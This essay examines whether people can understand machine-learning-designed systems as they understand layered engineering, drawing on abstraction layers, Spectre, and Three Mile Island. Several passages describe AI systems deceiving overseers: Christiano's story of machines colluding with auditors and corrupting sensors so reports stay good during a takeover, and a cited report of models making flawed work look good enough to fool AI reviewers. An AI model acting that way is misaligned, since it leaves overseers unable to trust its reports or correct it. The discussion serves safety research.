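# Can people understand systems designed by machine learning the way they understand layered engineering?

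## The dispute and its terms

Engineers build large technical systems in layers. A phone app relies on an operating system, which relies on a processor, which relies on transistors, and different specialists design each of these. Nobody understands a whole computer or a whole telephone network. For each layer, though, somebody knows how it works, and the people who run the system know what that layer does. Here, an abstraction layer is a part of a system together with a simple, accurate account of what the part does, which lets other people use it without knowing its insides.

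In machine learning, developers let software learn from data instead of writing its instructions by hand, and the resulting system may work very well even though no one chose its internal structure. Researchers disagree about whether people can understand such systems the way they understand layered engineering. If they can't, those in charge may have to make do with outcome reports, which measure what a system achieved without explaining how.

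### The exchange of 2021

A short story by Paul Christiano and the comments beneath it laid out the disagreement concisely in 2021. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In the story, machine learning systems take over the design and running of factories, warehouses and robots. People understand everything for a while, but eventually nobody can say exactly what the robots in a factory are doing or why, or weigh quality against robustness and cost in a proposed machine. Developers used to train design systems to produce plans that human judges found sound. Once the judges can no longer tell whether a plan is sound, people have only results to go on. They know that the products sell, that the company pays its shareholders and that their cities survive the war games.

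Results are sometimes misleading to the people who rely on them. An automated financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports a strong quarter despite having no revenue. People respond by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, installing more sensors and auditing the auditors, which works for a time. Eventually the machines corrupt the sensors, so the reports stay good while people lose control. By then even the automated watchdogs are no help.

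An anonymous reader liked much of the story but rejected its central step. The reader argued that a person supervising a single machine learning system with a concrete, measurable job, such as mining or machine design, would not find it inexplicable. Today's technology stacks (the layers of hardware and software on which a product runs) are already enormously complex, yet someone understands each layer, and people know what happens at the layers that matter. A future mining robot might look like a cross between an animal and a fractal, but its owners would still have reports of how much performance the design gives for its cost. The reader granted that systems might deceive their owners but thought careful engineering could contain the risk, with help from auditing systems built only to find discrepancies.

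Christiano replied that this seemed like "the key question", and made two counterclaims. The first concerned who would do the understanding. People might come to relate to their machines as they now relate to organisms or ecologies, while AI systems understood those machines very well, and that was basically the situation he had meant to describe. He also accepted that outcome reports are a kind of understanding, but it was the kind that scared him, because people would struggle to learn from them about systemic risk: the risk that many parts fail together although each looks sound when judged alone. (He worried too about what happens when people push down the number of near misses, and other readers took up the objection with the example of a car.)

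The story, which he did not offer as a forecast, assumed a harder alignment problem, a more competent society and a worse ending than he expected. He guessed that it was around the tenth to twentieth percentile on each count. In the discussion, he said that the incomprehensibility of the machines' plans was one of the big ways in which the story was more pessimistic than he was. He thought that events would eventually become incomprehensible, but he expected more time to pass first, perhaps enough for AI systems to help solve the problem.

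Two years later, in a workshop talk titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano conceded much of the reader's picture. When a listener asked why human understanding should matter so much, he answered that most people already live among things they do not understand. He would know only that an Amazon warehouse somehow delivers things. Even a data centre felt to him a little like a biological system, since it recovers when someone damages it, and he has a sense of its purpose without knowing how the recovery works. He saw nothing inherently bad in this, or even in a world where only AI systems understand some things. He expected a change to a world where "there is no human who knows what's going on", but immediately softened this to say that most of those who make the decisions and know the details would not be human.

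Christiano also gave reasons for expecting human knowledge to decline. AI systems would see far more data about their own domain than any person and would think much faster. Someone who deploys an AI system today often has to understand it quite well, but the work of deploying it could also be automated. One listener objected to this last point, and Christiano agreed that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each.

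He stressed that the less people understand a domain, the more they must train systems by letting them act and seeing what happens, much as a breeder selects animals by how well they do rather than by studying how they make decisions. This practice could further reduce people's understanding and so increase their reliance on it, because selecting by results doesn't favor systems that people can understand. Christiano called the talk's conclusions speculative and put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely.

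### The objection in four premises

The anonymous reader wrote a paragraph of conversation and left some steps unspoken. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. In existing technology stacks, someone understands each layer.
2. That divided knowledge is enough for people to run the stacks safely.
3. Systems designed by machine learning will keep such layers.
4. Outcome reports cover whatever stays opaque.

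Conclusion: people will be able to run systems designed by machine learning about as safely as they run complex technology now.

Premise 1 combines two kinds of knowledge. Specialists have mechanism knowledge of their own layer, meaning that they know how it does its job. Most other people who depend on the layer have functional knowledge, meaning that they know what it does. An operator is the person responsible for running a system, as distinct from its designer or user. Operators typically have functional knowledge of many layers and call in a specialist when something breaks. The objection depends on the reader's qualification about the layers that matter. If these are the layers an operator must understand to predict, diagnose and correct the behaviour he or she answers for, the objection is easy to defend where they are few and hard to defend where they are many.

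The reader gave no argument for premise 2, presumably because phones and power stations mostly work. Premise 3 is a forecast that entered the comment only as a comparison with the present. Premise 4 is a fallback. If machine learning failed to produce layers that people can understand, the conclusion would depend entirely on outcome reports, and if those reports were good enough to support it, the layers would hardly matter. Christiano disputed premise 3 with his remark about organisms and premise 4 with his remark about systemic risk. He did not dispute the first two premises.

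The two people in this exchange were also talking partly about different things. The reader made a claim about one system with one measurable task. Christiano's disaster requires an economy full of such systems, in which machines build, inspect and report on other machines. Even if a mine operator can learn what she needs to know about her mine from its output per dollar, it wouldn't follow that a government could learn from a million such figures whether the whole economy was sound.

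Premise 1 is also arguably no longer true. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, likewise describes the inner workings of AI models as poorly understood. Companies now build such models into ordinary products, so today's stacks contain at least one part whose mechanism nobody fully knows. "Unprecedented" is probably too strong, since brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. But Christiano had in mind this same kind of use without understanding, and the reader's appeal to present-day technology works only if engineered systems are different. Amodei was hopeful,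 though, because recent advances had persuaded him that researchers might yet learn to interpret these models' inner workings.

A weaker version of premise 1 would require only that the knowledge be recoverable, not that anyone have it now. Companies run plenty of old software whose authors have left, and a competent programmer can still work out what it does from the code and the records. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on how people delegate work to AI agents, makes a similar distinction between oversight that requires the supervisor to understand what an agent did and oversight that asks only for approval or rejection, which a person can give without understanding the output at all. The paper accepts that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation when the approver has read the recorded reasoning. It objects to approving an output whose grounds nobody could retrieve if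 they tried. On this version of the premise, the useful test of a layer is whether someone could find out how it works, and how much effort that would take.

Premise 4 is now a question about tools in daily use. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites Christiano's story as one way present faults could lead to a takeover by AI systems. The essay reports that AI systems seem to be getting better at making their work look good faster than at making it good, especially when the work is hard to check. Sometimes an AI reviewer accepted a misleading write-up even when told to look for the specific kind of cheating involved. The evidence is mostly one person's experience with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on unusually difficult tasks, and the author gave about 70 percent odds that this exact behaviour would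 greatly diminish within a year. He was less hopeful about tasks on which human experts themselves often disagree, where operators most need reports they can trust.

### Three kinds of machine-learning-designed system

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, with adjustable numbers called weights that set the strength of each connection. Training uses examples to adjust the weights repeatedly so that the network performs better, as measured by a score called the objective function. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) write in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that developers specify an objective function and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm sets the numbers in the model, rather than the developers programming each one.

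Neural networks also have "layers", but in a different sense: each is a stage in a calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an image-processing model whose first layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and whose deeper layers might combine these into patterns such as faces. Training determines what each layer does, and nobody supplies the simple, accurate account of it that would make it an abstraction layer. Researchers may be able to write such an account afterwards, but experiments would have to show whether they can.

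A system is designed by machine learning if an optimisation process or a trained model, rather than a person, determined its internal structure. Trained networks are the most familiar kind. One example is GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. People chose its general architecture, data and objectives, but training determined its weights, the enormous collection of numbers that anyone inspecting the model would find.

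A circuit found by search differs from one engineered in layers. For example, an engineer might let an evolutionary algorithm wire a reprogrammable chip by scoring many candidate wirings, keeping the best and varying them for another round. Any electronics textbook explains the components of the resulting circuit, but no one planned how they are arranged.

A language model can also write code, as when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a payroll program. The operator then receives text in a programming language that people invented for their own use, quite possibly with sensible names and separate modules.

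These differences matter for premise 3, which could be true of the payroll program and false of the network that wrote it. Search tries candidates and keeps those that score well, while design builds a thing from parts chosen so that people can understand them. The trained network and the evolved circuit come from search. AI-written code is a mixed case. Search produced the model that wrote it, but the model learned to program from text written by human designers and may have picked up their habits.

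"Learned optimisation" can mean that an optimisation process built the system, which is the sense that matters for the dispute about layers. Hubinger and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for a trained model that itself runs a search, weighing possible plans or outputs against a goal represented inside it. They illustrate the difference with a bottle cap, which someone optimised to keep water in a bottle but which does not search for anything. Even if most things people build by optimisation were like the cap in this respect, the question of who understands their insides would still arise.

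The narrower sense does show a limit of judging by results. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical scores, and they behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. Researchers use "inner alignment" for the problem of a gap between the objective function and the goal a trained model actually pursues, and "outer alignment" for the problem of a gap between the objective function and what the programmers wanted. Christiano wrote his story about the outer gap alone. Its machines pursue a natural extension of what their training rewarded, which is outcomes that people will judge to be good in hindsight. He considered this one of the least realistic parts of the story, but it means that his case against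 relying on outcome reports doesn't require a machine with an unintended goal like reaching red things.

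## Abstraction layers in engineered systems, and how they fail

The first two premises of the objection are that someone understands each layer of the technology people already run, and that this divided knowledge is enough for safety. Both are easier to believe of a computer or a telephone network while it is working than after it has failed.

### What makes a part a layer

In *Search versus design*, AI safety researcher Alex Flint uses the term "helpful story" for the simple, accurate account that belongs to an abstraction layer. Flint calls a story simple if it is easy for a human to grasp, which depends on what the person already knows as well as on the story's length. He calls it accurate if people can treat the artefact as if it were no more complicated than the story without being harmed or surprised. For example, users of the database program Postgres think in rows and tables. Those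 words describe the bits in the computer's memory poorly, but anyone who adds a row can get the same row back.

A story like this tells people what a part does. Flint calls a layer a "comprehensible artefact" only if its parts are also comprehensible and there is only a limited amount of glue between them. A car qualifies because its engine and transmission have their own stories, as do the parts inside them. A tree does not qualify, even after centuries of botany. A neural network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs is a good abstraction layer, because a programmer can use it without looking inside. But Flint did not count it as comprehensible, since nobody at the time knew how to divide such a network into clear subsystems. Its users had functional knowledge, but nobody had the mechanism knowledge that premise 1 requires.

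Designers make parts comprehensible by deciding which details the rest of the system can do without. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program that takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints every version in alphabetical order. Most programmers of the time would have made each step a module (reading, rotating, sorting, printing), all working on the same tables in memory. Parnas preferred to have each module hide a design decision, which he called information hiding. In his version, only one module contains the details of how the computer stores the lines, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 40.

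Parnas then went through decisions that programmers might later want to reverse, such as packing four characters into each word of memory. Changing this would mean altering every module in the conventional version but only one in his. The way a program is divided also affects how much a person has to read. Nobody could follow the conventional printing module without knowing something about the modules for reading, rotating and sorting, so that version was "only comprehensible as a whole". He thought his own version avoided this, though he called that a subjective judgment.

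He pointed out that the two versions might be identical once a computer had translated them into machine instructions. The modules exist in the source code, the documentation and the division of work among programmers, and someone who had only the running program could not recover them from it. Whether people can recover knowledge of a system may therefore depend as much on its records as on the system itself.

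Hiding a detail is safe only if the rest of the system hardly depends on it. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run only their aggregate behaviour affects it. Simon's example was a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures are uneven at first, they even out within each room in hours and between rooms in days. Once the temperature within each room is even, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

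Simon thought this property was common in nature, but warned that very few of the systems one could imagine have it. He wrote that important complex systems without such a structure, if there are any, may largely escape our understanding, because following all their interactions would be beyond human memory and computation.

A machine with 1,000 parts has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of parts that might affect each other. If engineers group the parts into 20 modules of 50, each module has 1,225 internal pairs, for a total of 24,500, and there are 190 pairs of modules. That leaves 24,690 relations to understand, about 5 percent of the original number. A specialist in one module needs to know only its 1,225 internal pairs and its connections to the other 19 modules. Modules also make building faster. Simon imagined two makers of 1,000-part watches, whose unfinished work falls apart whenever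 they are interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the watchmaker who works without stable subassemblies takes about 4,000 times as long as the one who uses them.

The other 475,000 pairs, each joining a part of one module to a part of another, still exist. Engineers assume these pairs matter only through the 190 connections between modules, and so ignore them.

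### Contracts, from the logic gate to the program

Engineers can write the description of a part as a contract: if assumption A holds, the part guarantees G. For example, a logic gate is a small circuit that computes an elementary function such as AND. In transistor–transistor logic, a long-lived family of chips, a gate treats any input below 0.8 volts as 0 and any input above 2 volts as 1. If the inputs stay within those ranges for long enough, the output settles below 0.4 volts or above 2.4 volts, whichever the logic requires. Because the output ranges are stricter than the input ranges, an engineer can wire one gate to the next and tolerate up to 0.4 volts of electrical noise between them.

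Contracts compose in the same way at any scale. Suppose that part 1 guarantees G1 if A1 holds, that part 2 guarantees G2 if A2 holds, and that part 1 feeds part 2. If G1 is enough to ensure A2, the reasoning runs

A1 → G1 → A2 → G2,

and the pair has a contract of its own: if A1 holds, it guarantees G2. Whoever uses the pair can forget G1 and A2. Often part 2 also needs something that part 1 does not supply, such as steady power. Call this B. The contract for the pair then reads "if A1 and B hold, G2 follows", and somebody further up has to provide B. The reasoning must also start somewhere. If part 1 behaves properly only when part 2 does, and part 2 only when part 1 does, both contracts remain true while both parts misbehave.

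An engineer can use five gates to build a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry. It has three inputs, so a person can check all eight cases by hand. Thirty-two of these circuits in a row, each passing its carry to the next, add two 32-digit binary numbers. The contract is now about numbers instead of voltages: once the carry has had time to travel the whole row, the output is the correct sum, except that any carry out of the last place is lost. Testing all of the roughly 18 billion billion possible pairs of numbers would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second, but this is unnecessary because the eight cases and the rule for carrying prove the result for every pair.

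The instruction set, one level higher, is the list of processor operations available to software. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) treats an instruction set as a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state of the memory and registers (the processor's own small stores of data). A simple processor implements the rule correctly if its registers and memory hold the right values whenever an instruction completes and do not change in between. The maker is free to design everything else, so one program can run on processors with very different internal designs.

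A programmer writing a payroll program can add up wages without thinking about carries, but the adder's limits still affect her program. If she keeps the total in cents in a single 32-bit register, it will go back to zero at about $43 million. She needs to know this limit, but not the voltages or wiring that produce it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, quoted on the blog Computer Architecture Today, said the purpose of abstraction is not to be vague but to create a new level at which one can be "absolutely precise".

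### Does anyone know how their telephone works?

In *Designing Engineers* (1994), Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, recalls hearing a sociologist report that fewer than 20 percent of people know how their telephone works. The sociologist clearly meant more than knowing how to dial. If he meant knowing that a voice shakes a diaphragm, which moves a coil in a magnetic field, then most people would fail. But Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist himself knew how the network routes long-distance calls and suppresses echoes, how rival companies share it, or what part regulation plays. He ended up asking whether anyone knows how a telephone works. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* reproduces the passage.

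The answer depends on which of three claims is in dispute: that one person knows the whole telephone system, that each layer is known by someone (premise 1), or that the knowledge can at least be recovered. Bucciarelli's questions show that the first claim is false, but the objection never relied on it. His questions don't settle the other two.

In a comment on the same post, an engineer recalls working in 1977 on a team building an all-digital telephone switch. The team expected to organise it into elegant layers, but could not fit a century of analogue telephony into that design. Their employer lent them a veteran engineer named George, and all day programmers went to his office to ask what some old device would do after a certain sequence of signals. George thought about it or consulted his binders, and the programmers added his answer to increasingly convoluted code. If this one man's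 recollection is accurate, "someone understands each layer" meant in this case one veteran with a shelf of binders. If George had retired, others could still have worked out the answers from the binders and the old switchboards, but much more slowly.

Another commenter, discussing AI-written code, described a company as a chain of people in which understanding either exists somewhere or is "notionally recoverable". He admitted that many organisations find it hard to recover in practice. Recoverable understanding is enough for premise 1 only if operators can recover it in the time they have, which can be a week for a payroll bug but may be minutes at a reactor.

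### Leaky abstractions

Even when someone understands each layer, the simplified description of a layer can fail the people who rely on it. The programmer Joel Spolsky named this problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, a 2002 post on his blog Joel on Software. His law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example was TCP, the procedure computers use to send messages reliably over the internet. TCP runs on top of IP, a simpler procedure that may lose packets of data or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP checks what arrives and resends missing packets, so the connection appears dependable to its users.

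An abstraction can fail because an assumption behind its guarantee is false, or because the guarantee doesn't cover something the user needs. A network protocol can guarantee that messages arrive intact only if some packets get through, so the guarantee lapses when the cable is cut. If the network is merely overloaded, every message arrives intact but slowly, and the guarantee never covered speed. Many of Spolsky's other examples are of this second kind. A database may take thousands of times longer to run one query than another that is logically equivalent. To find out why, a programmer has to examine the steps the database carried out, which the query language was supposed to make unnecessary. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working" but do not save us time learning. *Leaky abstractions and hockey stick learning curves* (2009) offers programmers the rule of thumb that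 they should keep learning lower layers until the abstractions no longer leak.

Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes a reply that Spolsky's law is "overly dogmatic". The reasons given are that software for arithmetic on very large integers gives the same answers whatever multiplication circuit it runs on, and that without abstractions all code would be interdependent and impossible to maintain. The point about maintenance is right, and Spolsky would hardly deny it. The arithmetic is a weaker example, because cryptographic systems such as RSA do this sort of arithmetic, and the time they take to compute a correct answer can depend on a secret key. *Timing Leaks Everything* (2018) recounts that Paul Kocher published a paper on timing attacks against such systems in 1996.

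### Spectre and Meltdown

Reineke shows the problem with a toy processor. Its division circuit takes 32 clock cycles, except when the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one. The processor counts as correct because the definition of correctness compares the contents of registers and memory and ignores timing. Yet anyone who can time a division can tell whether the divisor is 0 or 1, even if the divisor is supposed to be secret.

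*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that real processors had a much more serious flaw of this kind. The flaw was found in chips from Intel, AMD and ARM, and billions of devices had the vulnerable features.

1. A program reaches a fork whose direction depends on a value in memory. Fetching that value can take several hundred clock cycles, so the processor saves a checkpoint, predicts the direction and carries on. This is speculative execution.
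2. An attacker arranges for the prediction to be wrong. The processor briefly runs instructions that the program should not have run, and they touch secret data.
3. The true value arrives, and the processor restores its registers from the checkpoint. By the standard of the instruction set, the mistake never happened.
4. The cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, does not go back to its earlier state. Its contents now depend on the secret.
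5. The attacker measures how long certain reads from memory take. Data in the cache comes back faster, and the pattern of fast and slow reads reveals the secret.

Meltdown, a related attack that Kocher and colleagues summarise, exploited a weakness of Intel processors, which run some instructions before earlier ones have finished. An ordinary program tried to read memory reserved for the operating system. The processor blocked the attempt, but only after later instructions had left traces of the forbidden data in the cache.

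In both cases the processor delivered the results its makers had guaranteed, but the harm came through timing, which the guarantee did not cover. In *Why 'Correct' Computers Can Leak Your Information*, Mark Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, traces this omission to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Manufacturers have since specified instruction sets without reference to timing, although the hidden machinery beneath them exists to save time. By Flint's definition, the instruction set had always been an inaccurate story, because relying on it could lead to harm. Hill concluded in a primer for fellow specialists that the most important interface between software and hardware was inadequate to protect information.

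This counts against premise 2 because premise 1 was true. Someone understood each layer, but for years that was not enough to reveal what the layers did together. Chip designers understood speculation and caches, and cryptographers had known about timing attacks since 1996. But designers assumed that mistaken speculation was harmless to security, since the processor undid its results. The Next Platform, a technology news site, quotes a speaker who admitted that "some of us" had missed the problem for 15 to 20 years.

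The people who depend on a layer may also be unable to find out how it works. According to Reineke, manufacturers do not publish enough detail about their processors to guarantee security. Outsiders therefore have to experiment, and they can reach different conclusions about details the manufacturer presumably knows. One group had inferred that a branch predictor in an Intel processor used 30 bits of an instruction's address, but experiments by Kocher and colleagues suggested that 20 were enough.

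Premise 2 still holds after Spectre if it means only that the risks are tolerable, since people went on using computers for banking and medicine the whole time. But it is false if it also means that experts on the separate layers will notice the dangers between them.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow had made a more general case against relying on sound parts. He argued that some technologies are prone to accidents in which small failures, each manageable on its own, interact in ways that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is organised, not because they are frequent.

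Perrow's leading case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not help at first because someone had left their valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Cooling water was escaping through the valve, while another instrument suggested that there was too much water. The operators therefore cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor core melted.

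Perrow argues that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system vulnerable. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that there is little time to stop and think. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads quickly to the others. Nuclear plants have both properties. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions, and Perrow thought that society should abandon nuclear power.

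A valve stuck at Three Mile Island, but the light worked as its designers intended and still misled the operators. In the example of the 1,000-part machine, Perrow's accidents come from the 475,000 pairs of parts that engineers leave out, and tight coupling leaves an operator no time to go through them.

Other researchers found this too gloomy. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do complex and dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff raise the alarm. Their findings support premise 2 in the organisations they studied, but also show how much work it takes, since people there spend a great deal of effort watching what happens between layers as well as knowing their own.

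### How people repaired the failures

In these cases, it eventually helped that someone could go down a layer and find the cause. More than two hours into the accident at Three Mile Island, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and the operators closed a second valve in the same pipe. Investigators later reconstructed the sequence, and regulators required plants to show operators the actual position of such valves, so that operators would not have the same false belief about the layer below.

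Fixing Spectre also depended on people who knew how processors worked. Hill lists software changes that limit speculation, keep secrets in separate areas of memory or clear the cache, and hardware changes that disable features or require new chips. Meltdown was easier to fix, and a widely used patch called KAISER blocked it but not Spectre. The software fixes can slow computers down, and some depend on features that manufacturers never documented. Hill presents a choice between patching new variants as they appear, much as society manages crime, and redefining the instruction set so that designers can prove what information a processor will not leak. He favours the second option but concedes that it may not be completely possible.

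Researchers have begun to write the missing clauses as leakage contracts. In such a contract, as Reineke describes it, hardware designers specify which information a program may reveal through side effects such as timing. If a contract allows every memory address to leak, for example, programmers must keep secrets out of addresses. The toy processor's contract needs only one clause, which allows the divisor to leak. A processor satisfies its contract if an attacker can never distinguish two runs whose permitted leaks are identical.

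These contracts also rest on assumptions, which some real processors violate. *Granite* (2026), a paper on verifying leakage contracts, gives the example of HACL*, a cryptographic library whose developers assumed that integer multiplication always takes the same time. This is false on some ARM and Intel-compatible processors. Engineers can find such a mistake by checking how the processor multiplies, and then change either the code or the contract.

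The time needed to trace a problem to the layer below varied widely in these cases. Spolsky wrote that a bad leak could take a programmer two weeks to track down, the operators at Three Mile Island needed more than two hours, and computer architects took most of two decades. Each search ended at something an engineer had put there for a purpose and could explain, whether a valve, a cache or the steps of a database query.

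## What an operator needs to know, and at which layers

To stop the leak at Three Mile Island, someone had to know whether the relief valve was open, but nobody had to understand its metallurgy. Which layers a person needs to understand depends on their role and task. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2006) found in *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* that managers worked mainly with a system's purposes and abstract functions, while operating staff worked with its physical functions and form. They argued that both groups and the technology form one problem-solving system. An operator can therefore do without some knowledge if someone within reach has it.

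### Four ways to divide the knowledge of a pump controller

Suppose a controller keeps a town's water tank about half full. A sensor measures the level h as a percentage of the tank's height, and a short program written by an engineer sets the pump's speed s as a percentage of its maximum:

s = 50 + 2 × (50 − h), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

At a level of 50, the pump runs at half speed. If the level falls to 40, the speed rises to 70, and at 25 the pump runs at full speed. Suppose a second town gives the same job to a small neural network trained on records of good operation. The network takes four inputs (the level, its rate of change, the demand for water and the time of day) and passes them through two layers of 64 units each. It has 4,545 adjustable numbers.

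In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the system represents information, and the implementation level covers the hardware. Both towns can say at the computational level that the controller matches supply to demand, and can describe the chip it runs on, but only the first town can state the procedure it follows.

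A correct account at the computational level can still leave an operator unprepared. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that logic and grammar usefully describe the problems that modern neural networks solve, but that the networks' actual processes explain behaviour that doesn't fit those descriptions. For example, changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. An operator who knew only that the model was supposed to refuse such requests would have no reason to expect these changes to matter.

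The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides this knowledge differently, into three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data used then. A person can have any one of these without the others. The first town's engineer may know the formula but not how the code handles a missing sensor reading. Even if she also knows the code, she may not know why the tank ran dry when the sensor stuck at 50 and kept the pump at half speed.

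Creel gives real examples of each problem. Climate model programmers add fixes that make the model run but have no theoretical justification, and these can change the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors unknown to their field. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which nobody could discover by reading the program. Creel notes that her functional and run transparency resemble Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels. Her account has no counterpart to his computational level, so a person could have all three kinds of transparency and not know what the pump was for.

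Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, proposed two stricter criteria in 2016. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The formula meets both criteria, since the 50s are the target level and the normal speed, and the 2 is how strongly the pump reacts. The network needs 4,416 multiplications for each decision. At ten seconds each, they would take a person a little over 12 hours, and the tank might overflow in that time. The person would also have no explanation for any of the numbers they multiplied.

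Creel objects that following one calculation from start to finish is not enough to understand a whole model, since the one path a person can follow might be the one that immediately produces an error message. She thinks a person also needs to know how the parts relate. ARC, an alignment research organisation founded by Christiano, argues similarly in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that inspecting neurons one at a time would not show that a model is honest. No single neuron can deceive anyone, and any deception would lie in how the neurons interact.

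Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, designed his scheme for people running industrial plants. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, describe five levels, which for the pump would be:

- Functional purpose: the town has water.
- Abstract function: the water entering the tank balances the water leaving it.
- Generalised function: a feedback loop corrects the level.
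- Physical function: a motor turns the pump, and valves open and close.
- Physical form: the pump is a particular size and sits behind a particular door.

Operators rarely need all five levels at once. They usually attend to one level (what is happening), the level above (why it should happen) and the level below (how it happens). When something goes wrong, they look to higher levels to judge how serious the effects are, and to lower levels to find the cause and a way to fix it.

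Moving up the hierarchy adds information as well as removing detail. An engineer could measure every bolt of a plant and still not know what state it should be in, and Rasmussen and Lind say that much of that information has to come from the designer. People who train a controller can describe its purpose at the top and its hardware at the bottom. Nobody could have written down a reason for the 128 units in between, except that training left them with numbers that worked.

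### An experiment with two displays

Rasmussen's hierarchy is easier to test than the other schemes because engineers can build displays from it and see whether people find faults more often with them. The dissertation *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* reported that no earlier experiment had compared such a display with another type. *Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) describes a comparison using a simulated plant in which two pumps and six valves supply two heated reservoirs.

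One display showed the settings of the pumps, valves and heaters, along with the temperature, volume and demand for each reservoir. The other added flow rates and pictures of the mass and energy balance. If more water was leaving a reservoir than entering it, this display showed a funnel wider at the bottom than at the top. The participants were 12 graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering and 12 from outside science and engineering.

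Each student used both displays, in an order that varied between students. They watched sequences of 25 to 30 seconds, estimated the final values of 34 variables and then diagnosed what they had seen. In some sequences the plant was working normally, while in others it had a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. Half the sequences combined readings from different runs, so the readings no longer obeyed the laws of physics.

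The students diagnosed the plant's condition better with the fuller display on each of three measures Vicente used (p < 0.001 for each): telling real sequences from impossible ones, telling normal operation from faults as well, and naming the exact condition. In the main analysis, engineers and novices did not differ significantly, and there was no sign that engineers gained more from the fuller display.

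The result supports Rasmussen's claim that operators need to know a system's functions as well as its equipment, but it is weaker evidence about why. The fuller display presented 34 variables and the other only 16, so the students may have benefited from the additional measurements rather than from their arrangement into levels. When an open valve was blocked, for instance, the simpler display still showed it as open, and students had to infer from the reservoirs that no water was coming through. The students also only watched the plant and did not run it. *Ecological interface design and computer network management* reports a similar advantage in a simulation of the University of Toronto's network, with 220 nodes. People detected faults faster with the fuller display, and diagnosed them more accurately when there were many faults.

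### The light that reported a command

The relief valve at Three Mile Island posed the same problem as the blocked valve, but in a real reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the command to close had been sent.

On most days this made no difference, because the valve responded correctly to commands. Rasmussen and Lind describe how operators notice which indications go together and then rely on one or two convenient signs of the plant's state. They call this generally very efficient but "disastrous when faults change the system's behaviour". In contract terms, the light guaranteed something about the valve only on the assumption that the valve worked, and the operators needed the light most when the valve failed.

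Other readings were inconsistent with the light. According to BTW Media, a technology news site, the drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, water was collecting in its sump and the coolant pressure was falling. The leak still lasted about two hours and 22 minutes. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes, since a command to close is "not an adequate proxy". It also blames an excess of alarms. The operators could have worked out the valve's true position from the control room, but only by combining scattered readings under pressure and doubting a light that had usually been right.

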